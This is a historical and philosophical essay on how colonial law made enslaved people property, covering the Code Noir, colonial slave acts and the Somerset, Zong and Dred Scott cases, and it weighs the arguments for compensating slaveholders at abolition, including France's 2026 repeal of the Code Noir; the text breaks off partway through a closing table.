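# Property in enslaved people and the compensation paid to slaveholders at abolition

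## How law turned people into property

Slavery in the European colonies of the Americas, and in the countries that grew out of them, was a system of property as well as labour. From the seventeenth century into the nineteenth, courts in Jamaica, Virginia or Martinique enforced one person's claim to own another much as they enforced a claim to a horse or a field. Governments that abolished slavery therefore had to decide whether to compensate the owners, and several did. Britain set aside £20 million for slaveholders under an Act of 1833, and the United States paid owners in Washington, D.C., in 1862. In 1825 France demanded an indemnity, or compensation for losses, from Haiti, whose people had ended slavery themselves by revolution. The formerly enslaved received nothing from any of these schemes.

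What owners lost at abolition depended on what they had legally owned. Many slave codes classed enslaved people as chattels, or movable property. Legal title is ownership that the courts of a given time and place would enforce, whether or not it was just.

### What an owner could do

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate powers: to use a thing, keep others away from it, sell it, pledge it for a loan, and leave it to one's children. Owners have more of these powers over some kinds of property than over others. English law divided property into real estate, chiefly land, and chattels such as money, furniture and livestock. Wilson (2021) explains in *Chattel*, a study centred on South Carolina, that owners could dispose of chattels with little restriction, while the rules on land protected heirs and limited what owners could do. Slaveholders exercised nearly every power in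 the bundle over human beings.

Sale was the most basic of these powers, but at first it was insecure. Before the 1670s, a merchant in Barbados who sold a captive on a market day could safely accept only the goods or money the buyer had in hand, because he had no dependable way to sue for the rest. Owners also could not easily recover someone who ran off to another master. *Creating a Common Law of Slavery for England and its New World Empire* (Brewer 2022) dates the change to *Butts v. Penny* (1677), in which judges whom Charles II could dismiss at will held that people could be "goods" if they were infidels. Brewer disputes the view of most historians that the colonies built slavery for themselves, beyond the reach of English justice. On either account, owners eventually could bring the ordinary lawsuits for goods, including trover, an action against someone who has wrongly kept another's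 property.

A lawyer's notebook shows how ordinary those lawsuits became. In the 1790s John Phillips of South Carolina copied out a model pleading in trover for a "Negro woman Slave". Wilson reports that Phillips later struck out those words and wrote in "iron gray horse". The notebook also held a form for suing a man who had beaten a slave. The owner was the plaintiff in such a suit and received the damages. Another form was for a buyer who had paid a sound price for an "unsound" person.

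Owners could also hire people out, by the day or the year, and keep what they earned. They were mortgaging people as early as 1643, when Gerard Hawtaine of Barbados mortgaged 124 acres for 12,800 pounds of cotton. In the deed, which Brewer quotes, he also put up as security the growing crop, "2 negroes", four English servants, some horses and a herd of pigs. The clerk named the four servants but not the two Africans. Such a mortgage gave the lender a claim on the people as well as the land if the borrower failed to pay. Insurers covered captives at sea as cargo, and in the nineteenth century some American companies insured the lives of enslaved workers, with the payout going to the owner.

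Enslaved people could pass to a new owner through inheritance or debt, without a voluntary sale. Under a Virginia statute of 1705, when a slaveholder died without a will and left several children, the widow received her share of the enslaved people, and one heir took the rest and paid his or her brothers and sisters their portions of the appraised value. A creditor who won a judgment could have the sheriff seize the debtor's slaves and auction them, which often split families among different buyers.

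Slaveholders' most far-reaching power was over children not yet born, because title to a woman was in effect title to her descendants, with no time limit. In 1662 Virginia's assembly provided that a child would be free or enslaved according to the mother's condition. English law had traced a child's status through the father, so the new rule benefited men who fathered children by women they owned, since they could hold those children as property. French colonial law also based a child's status on the mother's. Virginia's 1705 statute refers to enslaved people and "their Increase", the word farmers used for calves and lambs, and some wills left a woman to one heir and her future children to another.

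### Movables in French law, land in some English colonies

The best-known slave code is the French Code Noir, or Black Code, an edict of sixty articles on the slaves of the American islands that Louis XIV issued in March 1685. Publishers and officials began to call it the Code Noir in 1718. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi portant abrogation du Code noir* (Mathiasin, 2026), a report to the French National Assembly, reprints the central provisions. In article 44 the king declared slaves to be *meubles*, or movable property. Under the article, they entered the common property of a married couple, heirs divided them equally with no extra share for the eldest, and a creditor's mortgage did not follow them to a new buyer. In article 28 he declared that slaves could own nothing. Anything they gained by work or gift belonged to the master, and their promises and contracts were void.

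The Code Noir classed enslaved people as movable property but did not always treat them that way. Article 47 barred creditors from seizing and selling a husband, wife and young children separately if one master owned them all. Article 48 barred creditors from seizing plantation workers aged fourteen to sixty for debt unless they also seized the plantation or were owed the workers' purchase price. For that purpose, the law treated the workers as part of the estate.

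England had no equivalent edict. Colonial assemblies wrote the slave codes, and several of them declared enslaved people to be real estate. Barbados did so in 1668, in an act reproduced in *Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World*, an online collection of statutes. The act made slaves "Estate real, and not Chattels". The assembly's stated reason was that an heir or widow should not inherit "bare Land without Negroes to Manure the same". If the workers passed to one claimant and the fields to another, the plantation was worth little to either.

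This threatened creditors, since English law made it hard to seize land for an ordinary debt. In 1672 the Barbados assembly therefore passed a second act, also in Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World, to clarify that slaves remained chattels for the payment of debts and were real estate for everything else. Under *Real Estate*, the same source lists the titles of a Nevis act of 1680 "affixing" slaves and boiling coppers to the freehold and another of 1689 turning the slaves of people who died without a will back into chattels.

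Virginia's act of 1705 shows how far legislators could separate the rights that make up property. The act, reprinted in Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World as *An Act declaring the Negro, Mulatto, and Indian Slave this Dominion, to be real Estate*, classed slaves as land, but its provisos limited that status almost entirely to inheritance. Captives whom a merchant had not yet sold stayed personal property. Creditors could seize slaves like any chattel. Sellers had to record sales of land but not of slaves. Owning slaves without land did not make a man a freeholder, so it did not qualify him to vote.

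South Carolina's colonists followed the custom of the slave trade, treated enslaved people as chattels from the beginning, and wrote this into the Negro Act of 1740. According to Wilson, the reason was commercial, since British merchants would lend to planters whose enslaved workers a creditor could easily seize.

British merchants had complained for years that Jamaican courts refused to let them take slaves for debt and that Virginians avoided paying their debts. In 1732 Parliament passed an Act that made "Houses, Lands, Negroes" and other real estate throughout the colonies liable for debts "in like manner as personal Estates" (quoted from the Maryland State Archives' copy of *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland*, 1912). Creditors could then claim enslaved people for debts however a colonial assembly classified them. Barbadian planters protested that the Act would ruin them.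 In 1797 Parliament repealed the part of the Act that covered enslaved people.

Historians disagree about how much the legal differences between the empires mattered to enslaved people. Wilson repeats the view that French and Spanish law treated a slave as an inferior kind of subject, who could occasionally appeal to the crown for protection, while English colonists recognised only property. Brewer likewise thinks the common law made people property more completely than continental law did. The historian Frédéric Régent, quoted by Mathiasin, argues instead that the enslaved did not know of the provisions in their favour and that the master's authority was absolute. The Code Noir gives some support to both views. Article 42 forbade masters to torture or mutilate slaves, on pain of losing them, but Article 38 ordered the king's officers to cut off a runaway's ears after a month's absence, cut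 the hamstring for a second escape, and kill the runaway for a third.

### Answerable as persons

The law treated enslaved people as property when owners sold or mortgaged them, but held them responsible for their actions when magistrates accused them of an offense. Colonial legislatures forbade them to gather, drink, travel without leave or carry weapons, and the Code Noir set punishments for theft and for striking a free person. Such rules make sense only for people who can understand an order and decide to disobey it.

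Colonial law held enslaved people responsible for crimes but denied them the usual legal protections. In Barbados, justices of the peace and local landowners tried enslaved defendants without a jury because the assembly thought the "Baseness of their Condition" made them unworthy of one. In most English colonies, enslaved people could not testify against a white person. A statute in *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws* made it lawful to kill a runaway who hid, harmed the inhabitants and resisted capture.

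The law most openly treated enslaved people as both persons and property when it executed them, because courts punished them for crimes while the treasury reimbursed their owners. Article 40 of the Code Noir applied when a court condemned a slave to death on the accusation of a master who had no part in the crime. Two leading residents of the island appraised the slave before the execution, and the master received that price, funded by a levy on other slaveholders for each slave they owned. Virginia also paid owners for slaves whom its courts hanged. Long before abolition, slaveholders were used to the idea that a government that destroyed their title to a slave for a public purpose owed them the slave's value.

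Colonists knew that slaves were human, but they called them chattels because the legal forms had a category for chattels and none for enslaved people. Wilson finds little sign that the contradiction troubled them as they moved between the two ways of thinking.

### Somerset, the Zong and Dred Scott

Three cases mark how far the title reached. All of them have reputations somewhat larger than what the judges decided.

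Under Virginia law, James Somerset was the property of Charles Stewart, a customs official who brought him to England in 1769. Somerset left him in 1771, but Stewart's agents caught him and held him in irons on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. Somerset's supporters obtained a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify a detention to a judge. On 22 June 1772, in *Somerset v Stewart*, Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice of the Court of King's Bench, ordered his release. Mansfield said slavery was so odious that only positive law, meaning law laid down by some authority, could support it. He said no English law allowed a master to seize a man in England for leaving his service and take him abroad to be sold.

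Mansfield said in 1785 that the case had decided only that a master could not force a slave out of the country. It did not free every enslaved person in England, and during the argument he had remarked that a contract for the sale of a slave was valid there. The ruling changed nothing in the colonies, because the Act of 1732 was the kind of positive law he had required. Brewer reads the decision more broadly, as an attempt to overturn the law that Charles II's judges had made and an implicit challenge to slavery across the empire. The decision's reasoning points that way, because if slavery exists only where someone has enacted it, a legislature can also end it.

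The *Zong* was a slave ship owned by a Liverpool syndicate. Late in 1781, after a navigational mistake lengthened the voyage to Jamaica, its crew threw about 130 living captives into the sea over several days. The owners claimed on their insurance at £30 a head, arguing that water had run short and that the crew had sacrificed some of the cargo to save the rest. A London jury found for them. The insurers asked for a new trial, and in May 1783, in *Gregson v Gilbert*, Mansfield and two fellow judges granted it. The evidence was that rain had fallen before the last killings and that the ship still had water, so the owners had not proved that the killings were necessary, as their claim required. No record of a second trial survives.

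The judges in the *Zong* case decided a point about proof in an insurance dispute. They did not hold that the killings were murder, and nobody ever stood trial for them. They accepted that captives were insurable goods. Mansfield observed that the jury had treated the matter as if horses had gone overboard, and added that this shocked one very much. He had freed Somerset eleven years earlier, but the two decisions are consistent. Somerset was in court himself to challenge another man's legal right to hold him, while the *Zong* case was between two groups of businessmen disputing a policy, with no one representing the dead.

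Slaveholders' property rights reached their greatest extent in *Dred Scott v Sandford*. Scott's owner, an army surgeon, had taken him from Missouri to live in Illinois, a free state, and then in a northern territory where Congress had banned slavery in 1820. Back in Missouri, Scott sued for his freedom. On 6 March 1857 the United States Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Black Americans whose ancestors had been brought to the country as slaves were not citizens under the Constitution, so Scott had no right to sue in a federal court. He also held that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories, partly because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking property without due process of law. Scott's stay in Illinois did not help him, Taney held, because Missouri law determined his status once he returned. The Court formally ordered the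 suit dismissed for lack of jurisdiction.

Critics argued that if the court had no jurisdiction, everything Taney wrote about the territories was opinion without binding force. Justice Benjamin Curtis, dissenting, also disputed Taney's history, pointing out that free Black men had been citizens and voters in five states when the Constitution was ratified. Mansfield had thought of slavery as a local exception that applied only where the law establishing it applied. Taney took almost the opposite view, that property in a slave was like any other property and an owner could carry it into any federal territory.

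### Legal title and moral right

Taking James Somerset from Virginia to London changed which courts would help Stewart hold him, though Somerset himself was the same man. Title in this sense is a fact about institutions, so one can establish it by reading statutes and judgments without forming any view of slavery. One cannot determine from them whether Stewart had a moral right to hold Somerset.

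Legal ownership is easily confused with moral right. Some defenders of slavery argued that slaveholders had done no wrong because the law recognised their property, and a version of that argument underlies the claim that the state owed them payment. Some opponents have argued that slaveholders never really had title, since nobody can rightfully own a person. That is sound as ethics but poor legal history, because sheriffs did auction people and the buyers did get possession.

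People at the time already objected to slavery on moral grounds. Louis X of France had proclaimed in 1315 that by the law of nature everyone should be born free. In 1571, when a ship brought African captives to Bordeaux for sale, the city's high court ordered their release, ruling that France permitted no slaves. Mathiasin notes that the Code Noir went against the kingdom's own customs and public order. Louis XIV's government knew the principle but applied it only in Europe.

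In 2026, France revisited the legal status of the Code Noir, which was technically still on the books because no legislature had ever repealed it by name. French lawyers distinguish express repeal, in which a new law names the old one and cancels it, from implied repeal, in which a later law displaces an earlier one because the two are incompatible. The abolition of 1794 displaced the code by implication where it took effect, until Napoleon Bonaparte restored slavery in 1802. The decree of 27 April 1848, which freed about 250,000 people, displaced it permanently.

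Max Mathiasin, the deputy from Guadeloupe who wrote the Assembly report, brought a bill to repeal the Code noir. The National Assembly passed it on 28 May by 254 votes to none (Adamson, 2026, *French parliament votes to repeal slavery-era Black Code*). The Senate followed on 20 October by 320 votes to none, with 18 abstentions (Kommersant, 2026, *Сенат Франции отменил регулирующий рабство «Черный кодекс» XVII века*). The bill became law no. 2026-1015 of 2 November (Fontan, 2026, *Le Code noir officiellement abrogé*).

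The law repeals the edict of 1685 and every measure that applied, adapted or extended it, including the royal acts of 1723 for Réunion and Mauritius and of 1724 for Louisiana. In the wording of the Sénat's *Proposition de loi portant abrogation du « code noir »* (2026), it also recognises that the texts which reduced human beings to movable property are inseparable from the crime against humanity of slavery and the slave trade, which France had acknowledged in 2001. It requires the government to report within a year on colonial law still in force overseas and on the teaching of slavery in schools. The repeal changed nobody's status, land or money, and Pierre-Yves Bocquet of the Foundation for the Memory of Slavery told Adamson that it "will have no direct effect".

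In *Amendement N° 26*, four deputies (Nilor, Nadeau and colleagues, 2026) argued that repealing the code would rule out reparation, because a repeal applies only to the future and leaves everything done under the old law valid. They wanted the Assembly to abolish the code *ab initio*, from the beginning, as something that should never have existed. The Assembly rejected the amendment. The deputies were right about how repeal works, but it does not rule out reparation. A parliament can vote money to people its predecessors wronged, even if the wrong was legal at the time. France itself compensated slaveholders by statute, in a law of 30 April 1849 that was not repealed until 2017.

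### Ways to end the title

Because the title rested on positive law, a state could withdraw it, and states found four ways of doing so.

- A state could end it at once and pay nothing. The French Convention did this in 1794, and the United States did it for nearly all its slaveholders in 1865.
- It could pay owners in money for the people it freed, which is compensated emancipation. Britain, France and the federal government in Washington all did this.
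- It could pay in labour. In most British colonies a period of apprenticeship followed abolition, during which the freed had to go on working for their former owners, largely without wages.
- It could leave the living enslaved and free their children. Pennsylvania's free-womb law of 1780 freed those born after it passed, once they had served the mother's owner until the age of 28.

Some governments combined forms of compensation. Britain gave slaveholders both money and labour. Many free-womb laws also compensated them with labour, since the child had to work for years before going free. These laws removed only the owner's right to own the mother's future children, and she remained enslaved.

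Choosing how to abolish slavery was largely a matter of choosing who would bear the loss. Abolition without compensation put the loss on slaveholders and on creditors who held mortgages on enslaved people. Compensation shifted the loss to taxpayers. Apprenticeship and free-womb laws put it on the enslaved and their children, who had to work for their own freedom.

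## The argument that slaveholders were owed payment, and the replies

A person could think slavery abominable and still believe that the state should pay slaveholders when it ended. The entitlement argument for payment has four premises:

1. The holders had legal title to the people they held.
2. The state had created that title and encouraged people to buy it.
3. A state that takes lawful property for the public good must pay the owner.
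4. Freeing the enslaved is a taking of that kind.

If all four are true, the state owes the holders the value of the people it frees.

Speakers often mixed this argument with two others for the same payment. The precedent argument was that if a legislature abolished one kind of property without payment, no other kind would be safe. The price argument was that payment was the cost of getting abolition sooner or more peacefully, whether or not the state owed anyone anything.

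### Blackstone's road and Bentham's expectations

Lawyers could find the rule about takings in William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), a standard textbook in Britain and America. Blackstone imagined a new road that would benefit everyone but had to cross one man's land. His neighbours could not take the land. Parliament could make him sell, but it had to give him "a full indemnification and equivalent for the injury thereby sustained". Revolutionary governments soon wrote similar rules into constitutional law. Article 17 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man (1789) allowed the state to take property only for public necessity and after just compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution (1791) also required just compensation.

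Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, thought natural rights were nonsense but was as cautious about upsetting property as those who believed in them. He saw property as an expectation created by law. People count on keeping what they have and plan their lives around it. When the state breaks that expectation, it causes the pain of disappointment, and Bentham thought people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. He therefore made preventing disappointment a leading rule of property law. Slaveholders could appeal to this rule without defending slavery, because losing what they had counted on would disappoint them whether or not they deserved to keep it.

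Bentham opposed slavery. He wrote that he might hesitate over whose interests weighed more if every master had only one slave, but masters commonly held many. He wanted to end slavery gradually, for instance by freeing some of the enslaved whenever an estate passed to heirs, who had counted on the property less firmly than its owner. But his rule against disappointing expectations is a poor guide to who should receive compensation. An enslaved woman who has never had reason to hope for freedom is not disappointed when her bondage continues, so Bentham had to account for her suffering in some other way.

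By the 1820s many of the people with money at stake had never bought a captive. Such a person might be a widow living on an annuity from a Jamaican estate or a London merchant who had lent on a mortgage. Parliament had assured lenders by statute in 1732 that enslaved people were good security for debt. They could argue that they had relied on that statute and paid full value, and that the profits of the original kidnapping had gone to others long before.

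Slaveholders could also argue that the rest of the nation shared their guilt. In *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824), the Leicester campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick told British readers that by buying West Indian sugar they stood to the planter as "the receiver of stolen goods" stands to the thief. She estimated that they also paid about £2 million a year through the duty that kept rival East Indian sugar expensive. Heyrick wanted her readers to stop buying West Indian sugar, but the planters could use the same facts to argue for compensation. If the whole nation had taken part, it seems unfair that whoever happened to hold title to enslaved people when slavery ended should bear the entire cost of abolition. This is the hardest part of the entitlement argument to dismiss.

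### Title in court and title by right

In *Reflections on Negro Slavery* (1781), published under the name of a Protestant pastor, the French mathematician Condorcet denied that slaveholders had any title to the people they held. He argued that enslaving someone was worse than theft because it took away the victim's control of his time and strength and his ability ever to own anything. In his view, a law that freed the victim stopped tolerating an act that it should have punished with death, rather than attacking property. The sovereign therefore owed the master nothing, just as he owed nothing to a thief whom a court had made to return stolen goods. Public tolerance of a crime might rule out punishment, but "it cannot grant a real right to the profit from the crime". Slavery would still be a crime, he added, even if the whole human race voted for it.

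The book provoked defenders of the colonies. Pierre-Victor Malouet, a colonial administrator, wrote at the front of his *Mémoire sur l'esclavage des nègres* that reading the book had persuaded him to treat the subject more fully. Another pamphlet, *On the State of Negroes*, was aimed at the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, which Condorcet had helped to found in 1788. It criticized the Friends for considering only natural law and ignoring social and political relations, as if an empire with a navy and colonies were a state of nature.

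That complaint has some merit, since courts did enforce the title that Condorcet denied on moral grounds. But if the premise that slaveholders held title refers only to what courts enforced, it does not by itself show that the public ought to pay them. If it refers to a moral right, it assumes what Condorcet was disputing.

A better reply to Condorcet is that the thief in his comparison broke the law while the slaveholder obeyed it, and that governments should not punish people for what was legal when they did it. Condorcet answered that punishment requires an earlier law forbidding the act, but the duty to repair a wrong does not. He counted making a master free people, and feed those he had worn out, as repair.

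The slaveholders quoted Blackstone's rule on compensation, but he thought slavery contrary to reason and natural law. Roman lawyers had traced slavery to capture in war, to people selling themselves, and to birth from an enslaved mother, and Blackstone rejected all three origins. He argued that a captor may kill an enemy only in self-defence, and so has no right over a prisoner's life to exchange for the prisoner's enslavement. A sale needs a price, and nothing could be a fair price for a person's liberty, especially when whatever the seller received would belong to his new master. If neither capture nor sale could make someone a slave, children could not inherit slavery from their mothers.

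Abolitionists in the United States made it their policy to deny that slaveholders had title to the people they held. In December 1833, four months after Parliament voted to pay British slaveholders, delegates met in Philadelphia to found the American Anti-Slavery Society, which called for immediate abolition. The society's *Declaration of Sentiments* gave five reasons for paying planters nothing. Payment would surrender the principle "that man cannot hold property in man". Slavery was a crime, so it could not be treated as something to sell. Freeing a slave restored property to its rightful owner, the slave himself, and so took none from the slaveholder. The planters would lose only "nominal, not real property", since the people they had held would work better for wages. Finally, the enslaved were the ones who deserved compensation, if anyone did.

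### The buyer of a stolen horse

Condorcet's thief, Heyrick's receiver and the Society's "rightful owner" all come from the law of stolen goods. Slaveholders might have hoped that law would help them, since it has long included rules about people who buy stolen goods in good faith.

Under the general rule in English law, nobody can pass on a better title than he has. If a farmer unknowingly buys a stolen horse, he must give it back, however much he paid. He can sue the seller for the price, the seller can sue whoever sold the horse to him, and so on back to the thief, but the treasury compensates none of them. By this rule, a planter who had bought enslaved people in good faith would have had a claim against the trader, and the trader a claim against the captor, who was usually dead or out of reach.

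Some laws give more protection to people who buy stolen goods honestly. In England, a person who did so in an open public market could keep the goods unless a court convicted the thief. Under the French Civil Code of 1804, an owner could reclaim stolen property within three years, but had to refund the price if the holder had bought it at a market or from a regular dealer. If the French rule were applied to slavery, and an enslaved man were treated as the rightful owner of himself, he would have to refund the price a slaveholder had paid for him in such a sale. Many enslaved people did pay slaveholders for their freedom.

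The comparison is weaker on the question of innocence. The farmer cannot tell by looking at a horse that it was stolen, but a buyer at a slave auction could see that the person on sale had not agreed to be there. Condorcet thought later buyers resembled a man who has someone else do the robbing and shares the proceeds. He also considered the excuse that European traders had saved prisoners of war from execution. He allowed that someone who spends money to save a life may fairly ask for repayment, even out of the rescued person's future earnings, but the rescued person would then be a free man who owed a debt.

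Many of the people legislatures freed had been born on plantations, so nobody had bought them. Owners instead based their claim on the cost of raising them. Condorcet replied that their parents would have raised them if the owner had not taken away their freedom, and that a first crime could not give anyone the right to commit a second.

An owner who recovers a stolen horse can also claim for the work it did while it was gone. If the same rule applied to people, the slaveholder could deduct the cost of food and lodging, but would normally still owe money to any freed person who had worked for years. Heyrick reached this conclusion in answering the planters, who were demanding £64 million if Parliament freed their slaves, more than three times what it eventually voted. If they wanted justice, she wrote, "let compensation be first made to the slave" for years of unpaid labour and suffering.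 Strong defenders of property rights can agree with her. A writer at Econlib, a free-market economics site, thinks it beyond doubt on any libertarian view that a freed slave had a moral right to compensation from the master, but doubts that anyone can now measure what is due to descendants.

A defender of the slaveholders can object that the comparison with a stolen horse assumes what it has to prove. A horse counts as stolen because the law already recognized someone else as its owner, whereas colonial courts held that the captive belonged to the buyer. That is correct, but it means that the slaveholder's claim rests entirely on what the state had declared, and so becomes a complaint that the state misled him.

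### What Parliament had encouraged

The historical premise that the state encouraged slavery is hard to deny. The crown chartered companies to trade in captives, and Parliament protected the merchants who lent money with captives as security. Slaveholders concluded that they had invested trusting Parliament.

Heyrick called that plea "childish and futile". She argued that every kind of commerce was a speculation and that legislators changed the law all the time as knowledge improved. In her view, a craftsman who had lost his living to a new machine had a much better claim to protection than a planter, because the craftsman owned only his labour, while the planter could move his capital elsewhere.

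The planters could fairly reply that Parliament had invited lenders to treat people as security, whereas the inventor of the machine had never promised the craftsman anything. How much this helps them depends on when they bought or lent. Someone who lent money in 1740 had little reason to expect abolition. A buyer in 1824 had more warning, because Lord Mansfield had ruled in Somerset's case that only positive law could support slavery, and Parliament had since banned the slave trade. In 1823 the House of Commons had also resolved to prepare the enslaved for freedom, with "a fair and equitable consideration of the interests of private property". This was both a warning to planters that slavery would end and a promise to take their property interests into account.

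Shared guilt is a reason to divide the cost between planters and the public, but the planters were asking the public to pay all of it. Condorcet objected to making taxpayers pay even for the practical costs of emancipation, such as supporting the old and the sick, because that would burden the innocent to spare the guilty. He proposed a public loan that the colonists alone would repay, through a tax on their land. In a passage of *Capital and Ideology* (2019) quoted in *Slavery and Reparations* (2020), the economist Thomas Piketty writes that the British taxpayers who repaid the compensation debt were mostly modest or average families, because the tax system was highly regressive. These families had bought sugar, but few had made a fortune from it.

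The more serious objection is that these laws also harmed people other than slaveholders. If a state must compensate investors who trusted its slave laws, it must surely also compensate the people those laws kept in slavery, whose losses were far greater. This principle would not have led states to pay slaveholders alone.

### Whether freeing a person takes anything

Textbooks gave more support than actual practice did to the claim that a state must always pay for what it takes. No British court could have made Parliament pay, and Parliament had ended the slave trade in 1807 without compensating the merchants. The usual reply to the 1807 example is that merchants had lost future business, while planters were losing something they already owned.

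But governments also ban things that people already own. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the United States Supreme Court considered the case of a brewer whose brewery became nearly worthless when Kansas outlawed making alcohol. The Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had stopped him from using his property in a way the legislature thought harmful and had not taken it for public use. The historian Caitlin Rosenthal has suggested describing abolition similarly, as market regulation. She notes that abolition took property from slaveholders but also restricted what anyone could own or sell from then on, so that people could not sell even themselves.

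In Blackstone's example, a landowner gives up a field and the public gets a road, but a state that frees an enslaved man does not acquire him. The slaveholders' best reply is that Blackstone measured the payment by the owner's injury, which is the same whether or not the state gains anything. They could also point to a precedent, since colonial governments had long paid owners for enslaved people whom the courts executed. Those payments, however, gave owners a reason to hand over suspects they would otherwise have been tempted to hide, because an execution would cost them several hundred pounds' worth of labour.

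What the owner lost is also disputable. If the American Anti-Slavery Society was right that free workers would be "doubly valuable" to their former masters, there was hardly any injury to compensate. Few planters believed this, and Condorcet's economics may explain why. He thought free workers would increase a plantation's total output, but an owner who gave enslaved workers only coarse food and a hut might still keep more for himself. On that account, the slaveholder lost the power to pay less than a free person would accept, and compensating him means paying him for wages he could no longer withhold.

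### Those who sold in time

The precedent argument could persuade people who had no sympathy for slaveholders. A banker who owned no plantations could support compensation because he worried that his own bonds might be confiscated next. Piketty describes nineteenth-century Europe and the United States as "ownership societies", whose rulers defended property with almost religious fervour because they thought social order depended on it. In such a society, he argues, confiscating even property in enslaved people raised the question of what other property could be taken, which nobody in power wanted to discuss.

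In his example, two Jamaican planters have equal fortunes. One sells his slaves in 1830 and buys land in Kent and government bonds, while the other keeps his slaves. If Parliament then abolishes slavery without payment, only the second man loses his fortune, though both made their money in the same way. To treat them equally, Parliament would have to take the land and bonds too. It would then have to consider the first man's heirs, the merchants who had shipped the sugar and the banks that had lent the money. Propertied people could see no obvious limit to such confiscation, and many preferred to avoid it altogether.

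Piketty describes this as how elites thought, and he does not conclude that the slaveholders deserved their money. The unfairness between the two planters is real, but it is not enough to justify paying the second man. Paying him removes the unfairness by letting both men keep the proceeds of slavery. Taxing both would also remove it, and the revenue could have gone to the people they had enslaved. Piketty argues throughout the book for steeply progressive taxes on wealth.

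It is also not obvious that abolishing slavery without compensation would have led to the seizure of other property. A legislature that freed people because they were people would have given no reason to seize land or bonds, which have no claim to own themselves. Abolitionists thought they were defending property, beginning with each person's property in his own body and labour. Still, the argument is a prediction about how investors and governments would behave, so it can be tested by looking at what happened to other property after France in 1794 and the United States in 1865 abolished slavery without paying slaveholders.

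Compensation also sets a precedent. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action resembles other uncertainties that investors face, such as a change in fashion or a new competitor, which governments normally leave investors to deal with. If the state promises to cover losses from a change in the law, investors lose their reason to prepare for one and keep putting money into things the law may soon forbid.

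Suppose an enslaved man would sell for £100 if slavery were certain to last, and buyers see a 40 per cent chance that Parliament will soon free him without compensation. They will offer about £60. If they expect full compensation, they will offer £100, because they would lose nothing if he were freed. A promise of compensation therefore keeps prices high and draws new money into slaveholding just as the public is turning against it. If a buyer pays £60 because he expects no compensation, and Parliament then pays him £100, he gains £40 from abolition.

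This argument has limits. Some investors cannot insure themselves or spread their risks, and a government that never has to pay may legislate carelessly. Slaveholders who expect no compensation may also work enslaved people harder before abolition, or sell them to places where abolition seems unlikely. An abolition law without compensation therefore has to take effect quickly or forbid such sales.

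Kaplow (2003) later compared compensation with other ways of softening a legal change, including exemptions for existing investments and delayed or partial implementation. When legislatures ended slavery, they used free-womb laws to exempt existing titles and apprenticeship to delay full freedom.

### Paying without owing

The price argument for compensation is that paying slaveholders might be worthwhile even though they had no right to the money, just as a family can pay a ransom without admitting that it owed the kidnapper anything. Slaveholders sat in legislatures, lent money to governments and commanded militias, so they could resist abolition. The money might be well spent if paying them would end slavery years earlier or prevent a war.

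Condorcet combined the two positions. He argued that the sovereign owed masters nothing, but he proposed a gradual plan that gave them a lot. Children born after the law passed would serve their mother's owner until they were thirty-five. Anyone could free a slave at once by paying the owner a price from an official scale. He estimated that the last slave would be free after seventy years. In a note, he wrote that one aim was to let masters keep their slaves long enough to recover what they had spent on buying or raising them. He said he proposed this with a groan, as a forced consent to injustice, because politicians would dismiss immediate freedom as a fantasy. Like other bargains of this kind, the plan had a weakness, since the enslaved people who would bear most of the burden had no part in making it.

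The price argument and the entitlement argument imply different payments. Under the entitlement argument, the state owes slaveholders the value of their property, so it must pay all of them in full, including those with no influence. Under the price argument, the state is buying consent, so it should pay only the people who can block abolition, as little as they will accept, and only if abolition follows. Once abolition is secure, there is no consent left to buy. Haiti had been independent for twenty-one years when France demanded its indemnity, so the indemnity did not buy the end of slavery there.

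Politicians combined these arguments. Beauvois, in a history of the compensation debates, finds that people at the time considered more than slaveholders' rights and saw an indemnity as a way to reconcile economic, social and political aims. A vote for compensation is therefore weak evidence that the voter thought slaveholders had a right to it.

Supporting the price argument requires evidence of what would have happened without payment. This includes whether an abolition bill without payment had failed or would have failed, whether the members who blocked it changed sides when money was offered, and an estimate of how long the enslaved would otherwise have waited. Heyrick counted 800,000 people in slavery in the British colonies, so Parliament's £20 million came to £25 for each of them. If the payment brought freedom forward by ten years, it bought each year of one person's freedom for £2.50,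 but it bought almost nothing if abolition was about to happen anyway.

Heyrick thought that concessions to the planters had achieved nothing so far. Abolitionists had asked for gradual emancipation in the hope of meeting less resistance, she wrote, but the planters were as enraged as if the demand had been for immediate emancipation. She also believed there was a cheaper way to end slavery in the West Indies, because slavery there would become unprofitable if a tenth of the population gave up West Indian sugar. Her estimate was optimistic, but she was right to ask whether a cheaper method would work, since it was worth paying compensation only if none would.

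Compensating slaveholders in the United States would have been enormously expensive. *Slavery and Reparations* quotes Piketty's figures, which put the market value of enslaved people in 1860 close to a full year's income for all the states together. Piketty measures the cost of the Civil War by the federal debt it left, about 30 per cent of a year's income, and concludes that buying out the slaveholders would have cost three or four times as much as the war. *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War* (1975), by the economists Claudia Goldin and Frank Lewis, uses a broader measure that includes both sides' spending, the destruction in the South and the economic value of the lives lost. Its total is more than $6.5 billion, about twice the market value of the enslaved. By that measure, buying out the slaveholders would have cost the country less than the war, if they had been willing to sell.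 The border states refused Lincoln's offers in 1862, which suggests that many were not.

The American Anti-Slavery Society would have objected even to payment as a bargain, because paying for slaves at all gave up the principle that nobody could own them. The ransom example partly answers this objection, since a legislature can say openly that it is paying to remove an obstacle. But if it votes "compensation" for lost property, it writes into law the argument that slaveholders were entitled to payment, whatever its members privately think.

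### A purchase on credit

Suppose that a year before abolition, a planter buys an enslaved man for £50. The planter pays £10 and borrows £40 from a merchant, who takes a mortgage on the man. Over the year, the man's work brings in £12 more than his keep. Abolition then frees him. Leaving interest aside, if the state pays nothing, the planter is £38 worse off: he has spent £10, still owes £40 and has kept £12. If the planter goes bankrupt, the merchant bears part of the loss, but the seller keeps the £50 either way.

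| View | What the state owes the planter and the merchant | What the freed man can claim | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement argument | £50, of which £40 goes to the merchant | Nothing | Taxpayers |
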